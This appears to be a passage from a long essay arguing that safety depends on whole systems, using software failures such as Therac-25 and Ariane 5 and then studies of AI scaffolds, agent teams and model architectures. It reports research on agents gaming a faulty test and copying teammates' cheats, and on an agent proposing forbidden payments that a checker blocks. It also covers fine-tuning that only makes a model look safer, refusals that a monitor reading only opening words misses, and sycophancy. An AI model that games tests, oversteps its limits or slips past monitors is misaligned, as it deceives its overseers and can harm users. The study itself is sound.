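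A requirement can also shape a design without mentioning it. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of 99.999% availability, which they would classify as external behaviour. It allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so it probably rules out a single server that somebody has to restart by hand. The interviews and the document count are compatible because Chen and colleagues studied how requirements affect a design, while Eckhardt and colleagues studied what requirements describe.

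### Design flaws and security bugs

If security comes from structure, badly structured code should have more security bugs. Practitioners often say the link is strong. O'Reilly's *Architectural Risk Analysis*, for instance, attributes 50% of security problems to design flaws. *Towards an Architecture-centric Approach to Security Analysis* (Feng, Kazman and colleagues, 2016) looked for the link in the code and change records of ten open-source projects, including the Chrome browser, the PHP language and the Tomcat web server.

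They searched each project for four patterns that they regard as design flaws:

- Unstable interface: many files rely on one file, and they keep having to change along with it.
- Modularity violation: two files have no visible connection but repeatedly change together.
- Improper inheritance: a general component depends on a specialised version of itself, or other code has to use both.
- Cross-module cycle: groups of files that should be independent depend on each other.

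Few of the projects labelled their security bugs consistently, so the researchers identified these bugs with a text classifier they had trained on bug reports from Chromium, the project behind Chrome. In tests, 91% to 93% of the reports it marked as security-related were correctly marked. The researchers then grouped each project's files by number of design flaws and calculated the average number of security bugs per file in each group. The correlation between flaws and average bugs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.92, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Files involved in an unstable interface had almost five times as many security bugs as the average file.

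Tomcat is an example of how a design flaw could lead to bugs. Two of its configuration files had no visible connection, but programmers had changed them together 31 times, once to fix the same memory leak in both. A newcomer who fixed one would have no obvious reason to look at the other.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because averaging hides the differences between files. Suppose three files with no design flaws have 0, 0 and 6 security bugs, three files with one flaw have 0, 1 and 8, and three files with two flaws have 0, 2 and 10. The group averages are 2, 3 and 4, which lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the number of flaws is 1. Across the nine individual files, the correlation is only 0.22.

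The method itself also produces some of the link between design flaws and security bugs. It detects some design flaws from files that change together, and programmers who fix a security bug in several files change those files together, so the repair adds to the evidence of a flaw. Large files may also have more flaws and more bugs because they are large. The team's earlier work on bugs in general adjusted for file length, but the security figures are plain averages per file.

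Feng and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not prove causation, and that poor coding practices or rapidly changing requirements might explain both the flaws and the bugs. A project can sensibly use their results to decide where to look for security bugs, but not to estimate how many bugs reorganising the files would remove.

### Android's change of language

Android, Google's operating system for phones, provides better evidence, because its developers changed how they wrote new code and kept counting the same kind of flaw. In C and C++, a faulty program can read or write memory that it should not touch, and an attacker who can control the faulty write may take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent almost all such errors by either rejecting the program before it runs or stopping it at the faulty step.

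The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. The share had fallen to 36% in 2022, according to Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022). Google (2024) put it at 24% for 2024, and Vander Stoep (*Rust in Android*, 2025) reported that it had dropped below 20% for the first time. The yearly number of these flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and Google projected 36 for 2024. The number rose slightly in 2023, when researchers reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds, but the share still fell.

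Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The number of flaws could nevertheless fall quickly because most flaws are in new code. If people find and remove flaws at a steady rate, and a flaw survives for λ years on average, the density of flaws in code of age t is

d(t) = d(0) e^(−t/λ)

where d(0) is the density in new code. For Android, λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. Once the team mostly stopped adding memory-unsafe code, the flaws in the old code gradually ran out.

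The change was not a controlled experiment, because over the same years the team also introduced new tools for detecting memory errors and tested its old code more heavily. Google concedes that other factors may have contributed, but points out that other projects adopted such tools without a comparable drop.

The pattern of the decline also suggests that the languages were responsible, since only the flaws they prevent became rarer. Android's total stayed at roughly 20 vulnerabilities a month from 2019 to 2022, and Google's figures imply that other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. The new languages therefore made one class of flaw rarer without making the system secure in general. But that class was unusually dangerous. In 2022 it accounted for 36% of all vulnerabilities and 86% of those with the highest severity rating.

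Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but if flaws occur at random, the true rate is below about one per million lines with 95% confidence. The comparison is still somewhat biased in Rust's favour, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code.

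The one flaw, in a library for reading images, also shows that the language offers no absolute guarantee. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" and do some of the checking themselves. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way, including the section with the flaw. The team fixed the flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator, which places guard pages around large blocks of memory, would have turned an attack into a crash.

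Google could have stated its goal without naming a language, for example as "nobody can take control of a phone by sending it a picture". Testing alone could not have shown that Android met this goal. Google notes that people still find vulnerabilities in code that has been extensively fuzzed, meaning tested with large numbers of malformed inputs. The language gives engineers a reason to expect good behaviour on untested inputs. But the evidence that the language worked is a count of flaws, and anyone could count flaws in a system written in any language.

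### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A team can also adopt a recommended structure without getting the quality that the structure was supposed to provide. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voting program accepts the majority answer. Wrong majority answers would be extremely rare if the programs failed independently, but Butler and Finelli cite a 27-program experiment that found many shared failures.

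Knight and Leveson reported the details in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The programmers worked at two universities and did not cooperate. Individually, their programs were extremely reliable, and six of them never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

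Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, at NASA, had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. For an input chosen at random, one program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs written separately both fail with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be only E[θ]². The variance, Var(θ), is greater than zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than this even if their programmers work separately.

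Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that each program has a 10% chance of failing on it, and that no program fails on an easy input. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, but would do so on only one in a million if their failures were independent. A vote among three programs reduces wrong answers from 100 to about 28 per 100,000 inputs, whereas with independent failures it would reduce them to 0.3.

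Supporters of N-version programming replied that teams could achieve independence with better development practices. Knight and Leveson answered that this claim needed experimental support. The dispute matters in practice again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how programmers have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, a misreading of the specification may well appear in every one.

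A safety standard that required three separately written programs would be easy to enforce, since an inspector could count them. But the inspector still wouldn't know how reliable the answer chosen by vote was without studying how often the programs failed together.

### The Therac-25

Two well-known accidents happened after engineers moved working software into a new system. One involved the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed these overdoses in 1993.

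The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The main hazard was that the machine might fire the strong beam without the target in place.

The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the configuration was unsafe, whatever the software did. AECL left most of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from the older machines. AECL's safety analysis excluded any programming errors that remained after testing.

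At a clinic in Texas in 1986, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and did not register the whole correction. The beam stayed at X-ray strength, but the turntable moved to the position for electrons. The same thing happened to another patient at the clinic a few weeks later.

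A physicist in Chicago then found the same programming error in a Therac-20. Students there had sometimes blown the machine's fuses by entering treatments in unusual ways. The protective circuits had prevented overdoses, so the error had seemed only a nuisance.

An overdose in Washington State in 1987 had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. A setup routine added 1 to the variable on every pass to keep it from being zero. The variable could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL fixed this error with a small change to the program, and it also had to add hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

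### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 had two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement. Their software came from Ariane 4 and included a function that aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running briefly after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers left the function unchanged because it had worked.

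The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Programmers had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but left this one unprotected to save computing time because Ariane 4 could not gain enough horizontal speed in the first seconds of flight to exceed the limit. Ariane 5 took a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error, and the active unit did the same within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

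The designers had installed the backup unit to guard against random hardware faults. It ran the same program on the same data, so it provided no protection against a fault in the program. This made it even less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs, which different programmers had written.

The Board recommended changes to both the design and the testing. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. The Board also recommended testing the complete system with realistic input and as much real equipment as possible. The engineers had tested the rest of Ariane 5's flight system with simulated inertial units, which could not reproduce the failure.

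### Emergent safety or a missing assumption

Leveson argues from accidents like these, most fully in *Engineering a Safer World*, that safety is an emergent property of a system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and does not belong to any one part. Nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. A component can also be reliable and still contribute to an accident, as the inertial units did by shutting down exactly as specified. Leveson's "system" includes the operators, managers and regulators as well as the equipment.

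The Therac-25 fits this account well. The programming error that killed patients in that machine blew fuses in another. An engineer who examined only the software would have found the error but couldn't have said how dangerous it was.

Other engineers think the specifications left out too much. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that the Ariane 5 accident was a reuse error. The conversion worked only for numbers below a certain limit, and the programmers had assumed the numbers would stay below it without stating this in the code. If they had written the limit down as a condition for using the routine, the Ariane 5 team could have compared it with the new trajectory. In Zave and Jackson's terms, an assumption about the world that was true for the earlier rocket was false for Ariane 5. The Board found that the specification for the inertial units did not include Ariane 5's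 trajectory data.

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) disputes that the main causes lay in the software. He blames system engineering, both for failing to capture what the new rocket and its environment required and for the faulty design of the onboard computing system.

The missing-assumption reading is stronger for Ariane 5 than for the Therac-25. Somebody had worked out that horizontal speed could not cause an overflow on Ariane 4, so a team could have recorded the limit and checked it later. For the Therac software, the missing assumption was roughly "separate hardware will stop the beam if this program goes wrong". The programmers of the older machines may never have recognized this as an assumption, because the hardware was already there. To write it down, somebody would have had to study how the software and hardware worked together, which is what Leveson recommends.

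On Leveson's view, then, a complete specification for a component is hard to write, but people can still state safety requirements without a design. In her method, analysts start with hazards for the whole system, such as a patient receiving too much radiation, and turn them into constraints. They then use the system's structure to work out what each part has to do. The requirement "No patient receives more radiation than the doctor prescribed" applied equally to the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, but AECL's removal of the interlocks changed what the software had to do to meet it.

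### What carries over to trained models

Nobody designs a neural network part by part, and it has no source files whose connections a programmer could tidy up. The study of security bugs therefore applies at most to the scaffold around the model, and the textbook argument that designers give a system its qualities by dividing it into parts applies mainly there too.

Android's success depended on a precise rule that a language could enforce throughout the program. Payment approval, unlike honesty, also has such a rule. A program that checks an office agent's payments therefore removes one class of failure and leaves the others, as a memory-safe language does.

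The formula for shared failures carries over to AI models more directly, since it doesn't assume that people wrote the programs. θ(x) can be the chance that a model from a randomly chosen developer fails on input x. If skilfully forged emails are hard for models in general, a second model that checks the first will tend to miss the same forgeries. Suppose each model misses one forgery in 100. A company that multiplied the two rates would expect both models to miss one in 10,000, but the true figure could be as high as one in 100. To find it, the company would have to measure how often both models fail on the same email.

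Developers also reuse models far more freely than engineers reused the Ariane software, and Jézéquel and Meyer's remedy is harder to apply to a model. A programmer could have written down the largest number the conversion could handle, but nobody can list all the conditions under which a language model will behave as it did in tests. The Board's advice to test the complete system under realistic conditions is therefore more important when developers put a model in a new product.

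Removing a safeguard is risky for the same reason it was with the Therac-25. Suppose a separate program has checked an office agent's payments for a year, and the bank's records show no unapproved payment. That record is evidence about the model and the checker together, so it doesn't show that the company can safely give the model the bank login directly. The model may have proposed forbidden payments every week. Before removing the checker, the company should at least look at the log of proposals the checker refused.

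## Experiments that change an AI system's design

AI researchers can easily measure how much the rest of a system affects safety by putting the same model into several systems and comparing the results. Nobody deliberately did this with the Therac-25's software by running it on different hardware. The results should be similar everywhere if safety is a property of the model. But if it is a property of the whole system, as Leveson holds, a company can't learn how its product will behave by testing the model alone.

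### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only in a specified context. One of their examples is a phishing email, which might tell its reader to click on a link because of a deadline at work. An honest email could contain the same words. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

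The office agent has the same difficulty when a forged approval looks identical to a real one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. For example, email services already scan for malicious links, and a company can infer a customer's purpose better from hundreds of requests than a model can from one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they accept that their argument is weaker for accidents, bias and reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented.

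Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where anyone can judge whether a use is harmful, while O'Keefe asks where to put a safeguard. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse all requests for nude images, and accept the loss of harmless ones, even though the model can't judge consent.

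*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes AI safety work as divided between two professions. "Upstream" work assesses what a general-purpose model can do, such as help somebody make a weapon. "Downstream" work, which is traditional safety engineering, assesses a product in the setting where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the same robot's most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

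Car makers have a procedure for assessing a part without knowing which car it will go into. The standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found these parts difficult to assess. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

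### Six models in four set-ups

These arguments don't establish how much a model's behaviour changes when its surroundings do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured this by giving six leading models the same safety tests directly and in three scaffolds:

- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, falsehood and other faults, and the first copy may revise it once.
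- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines their answers.

The tests consisted of 800 questions on social bias, 817 on truthfulness, 500 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 500 requests that a model should either answer or refuse. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, but added the sycophancy test and one of the models later. The analysis covers 60,112 results.

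| Model | Safe answers when used directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy results) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
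| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the critic had effects well within 2 percentage points, the margin Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce added about one unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A scaffold can noticeably reduce safety and still explain almost none of the variation, because individual questions and models differ so much. Each result is either safe or unsafe, so if a proportion p of the results are safe, their variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.19 for p ≈ 0.74. The four average results, one for direct use and one for each scaffold, have a variance of only about 0.0009, just under 0.5% of 0.19. The benchmark's share is large mainly because the models resisted sycophancy only about a third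 of the time, which reflects how hard that test was and doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different models. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. Each model answered about 500 questions in each set-up, so chance alone would rarely change a score by more than about 6 points.

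A standards body that wants to know whether ReAct generally makes models less safe can use the average, which shows that it didn't on these tests. But a company that plans to run Opus 4.6 in a map-reduce pipeline needs the result for that combination, and can't work it out from the average or from Llama 4's result. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration, and warns against deciding whether to release a model based on a single safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

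### When the scaffold changes the test

Some of the damage from map-reduce came from the test format. The questions on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were multiple-choice, but the workers rarely received the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, 75 of the questions contained options before the model split them up. Options appeared in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of those to the second and 5 of those to the third. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to turn their replies into a choice.

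Gringras then gave the options back to every worker and repeated 200 of the questions on bias and truthfulness:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

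Restoring the options removed nearly all the loss for Opus 4.6 but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the missing text.

A separate experiment asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias, and from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%, so open-ended questions are not simply easier. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1%), but less often in open-ended form (60.0% against 75.0%). The scoring may explain part of these gaps, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers while another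 model judged the open-ended ones.

The requirement "Do not give biased answers" does not depend on a system's design, and it applies to all four set-ups. The multiple-choice test is less neutral because it works as intended only if the options reach whichever part of the system works out the answer. An evaluator who looks only at the final choice may not notice if the options don't reach that part.

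Scaffolds can also change behaviour without removing any options. With the critic, accuracy on bias questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. In another test, instructions to review answers aggressively for bias made models more likely to reply "cannot be determined", even when the passage contained the answer.

One limit of the study is that Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built most of the test software, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when Gringras excluded that model. Each scaffold also came with its own prompts, so nobody can say how much of an effect came from the structure rather than the wording. Finally, the tests cover only answers to questions, and a scaffold may affect an office agent's payments differently.

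### One agent or nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions specified that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

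No program could do both. The test data covered 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. A program that treated 27 patients with sepsis and nobody else would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task did not reliably predict its gap on the other.

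Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders tended to stick to their own part of the program, so teams ran the whole program on real data less often, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. The researchers compared several changes to the team, then recalculated the gains after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it:

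| Compared with the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (points) | Extra cases after controlling for the three behaviours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and it seems to have helped differently, by making the coders more cautious in their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable change across models and tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

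The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. For the news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. "Safer" also means more expensive here, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent's balance between safety and expense as the target. A hospital might prefer a different balance, but it would still want to know that switching from a single agent to a team changes the balance.

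### Agents that work for different people

In many settings, each person will have their own agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one coordinating agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The results below are for Claude Opus 5:

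| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user | A change that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that directs the others |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter instructions about booking |

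With the stricter instructions, the clinic team reached 95.3% and overtook the coordinator. This suggests that having separate agents was not itself the obstacle.

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or made group bookings, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but it had reached that agent's working text before the agent committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with no design change. Letting only a lead agent check out raised the success rate to only 47.4%, while blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

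A standard requiring every team to have a lead would therefore have helped with the computing budget but done almost nothing for the group bookings. More communication doesn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% versus 69.5%), perhaps because they still shared patient notes. Much of this study measures coordination rather than safety, but coordination failures can also cause harm, such as a missed urgent appointment.

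*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates one reason tests of individual agents can miss a group's failures. Groups of nine agents sent jobs to two services, A and B, and completed all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent first received a number, either the same one as the rest of the group or a different one. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether their numbers were the same or different, but the groups' results differed markedly between the two conditions.

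In a simplified example, each of nine agents chooses service A for two-thirds of the possible numbers and service B for the rest. If all nine receive the same number, they all choose the same service, and the group never completes all its jobs. If they receive independent numbers, then about half the time six or seven of them choose A and the group succeeds. A tester who watched one agent at a time would find no difference between the two groups.

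### How cheating spreads

Agents that read each other's work can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

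In the initial experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. Anyone comparing the two designs without accounting for the wording would have wrongly attributed the difference to teamwork.

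Seeing a teammate cheat had a large effect of its own. When a cheat was marked as accepted in the team's record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, after the record had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, cheating reached 30% three rounds after it first appeared, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The spread also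 depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem given to the networks.

The models differed greatly. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and gpt-5.6-terra 17%. One accepted cheat raised these figures to 86% and 58%, so gpt-4.1, which had looked more honest, became the less honest of the two. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in the record. That result supports O'Keefe, because the model kept to a rule when its surroundings encouraged it to do otherwise. But Vaid could establish this only by changing the surroundings, and tested only programming problems.

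### Safety training in other kinds of network

Researchers can move a trained model into a new scaffold, but they can't change only its network architecture. They have therefore mostly studied whether safety methods developed for ordinary transformers also work in other architectures.

The most important alternative is the mixture-of-experts design, which *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes as dominant among the most capable models. An ordinary "dense" network uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Some designs also have shared experts that process every token.

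The effect of safety training depends on which experts receive it. In an experiment on a Qwen1.5 model, *SEAL* (2026) applied the same training method either to the shared experts or to routed experts with about the same number of parameters. The model gave harmful results in 11.7% of tests when the shared experts were trained and in 24.6% when the routed experts were trained. A likely reason is that the routed experts received a weaker training signal, which the researchers observed with a related training method.

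*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning may make a model appear less risky by changing which experts the router selects, without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe behaviour. Dense networks have no router, so this failure can't occur in them. The fine-tuned model would count as improved under a rule about harmful answers but not under one about what each expert has learned, and only the rule about answers could apply to both designs.

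Even mixture-of-experts models may differ from one another in how they divide work among their experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared routing on harmful and harmless requests. The differences were concentrated in a few experts in OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts at a time, and in an OSS model that uses 4 of 32. They were spread more evenly in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. By one count, the entropy of the differences, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 3.17 for Mixtral, 1.66 for OLMoE and 1.42 for the OSS model. By another count, with a different system prompt, OLMoE matched Mixtral at 3.15. A tool for finding "safety experts" may therefore find them in one model but not in another, and the result may depend on the counting method.

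Diffusion models can learn to refuse harmful requests too. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, LLaDA and Dream. The untuned version of LLaDA gave unsafe answers to harmful requests 86.3% of the time, and the version trained to follow instructions did so 1.3% of the time. For Dream, the figures were 66.5% and 1.9%. The refusal forms differently than in an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, so the first words it produces are also the first words of its answer. A diffusion model can fill in any part of the answer at any step.

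Wang and colleagues found that words such as "sorry" typically appeared near the start of the text and within the first 8% of steps. When the model gave an unsafe answer, signs of refusal had appeared along the way in 98% of cases for LLaDA and 96% for Dream, but the model had kept the refusal words in only 4.1% and 2.0%. A monitor that reads only the opening words of a finished answer would miss these abandoned refusals. A requirement to refuse certain requests can apply to both kinds of model, but a requirement to monitor how refusals form would need a different test for each.

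### Tools for looking inside

Developers built most interpretability tools for transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, finds that the field's aims are largely independent of architecture but that many of its techniques don't directly apply to state-space and recurrent models. These models carry information forward in a hidden state that they update with each token, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly.

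At least one simple tool carries over to a different architecture. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to detect harmful requests in the transformer Llama. They then fitted a rotation that aligns Llama's internal activity with that of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, and used the same probe on Falcon-Mamba.

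The researchers measured the transferred probe's success as the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 1.00 on the main test. On a harder test, with a type of request absent from its training data, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of requests, the score fell to 0.33, which suggests that the two networks represent harm in a similar way. The probe also transferred to RWKV-6, a recurrent model.

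Where to read the signal depends on the architecture. In a transformer, Bosco and Srinivasan recommend reading the output of the attention step, which combines information from different tokens. Falcon-Mamba has no attention step, but the output of the block that updates its hidden state gave a score of 0.99. Two other quantities in the same block gave only 0.79 and 0.78. A regulator could therefore ask developers of both kinds of model for a working harm detector, but couldn't tell them to attach it at the same point.

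*DLM-Scope* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can interpret, also work on diffusion language models. Inserting an autoencoder usually makes an ordinary language model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of a diffusion model it can make them better. Anyone who used the loss in accuracy to judge whether an autoencoder was faithful would therefore have to interpret the result differently for each architecture.

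### Architecture, training or size?

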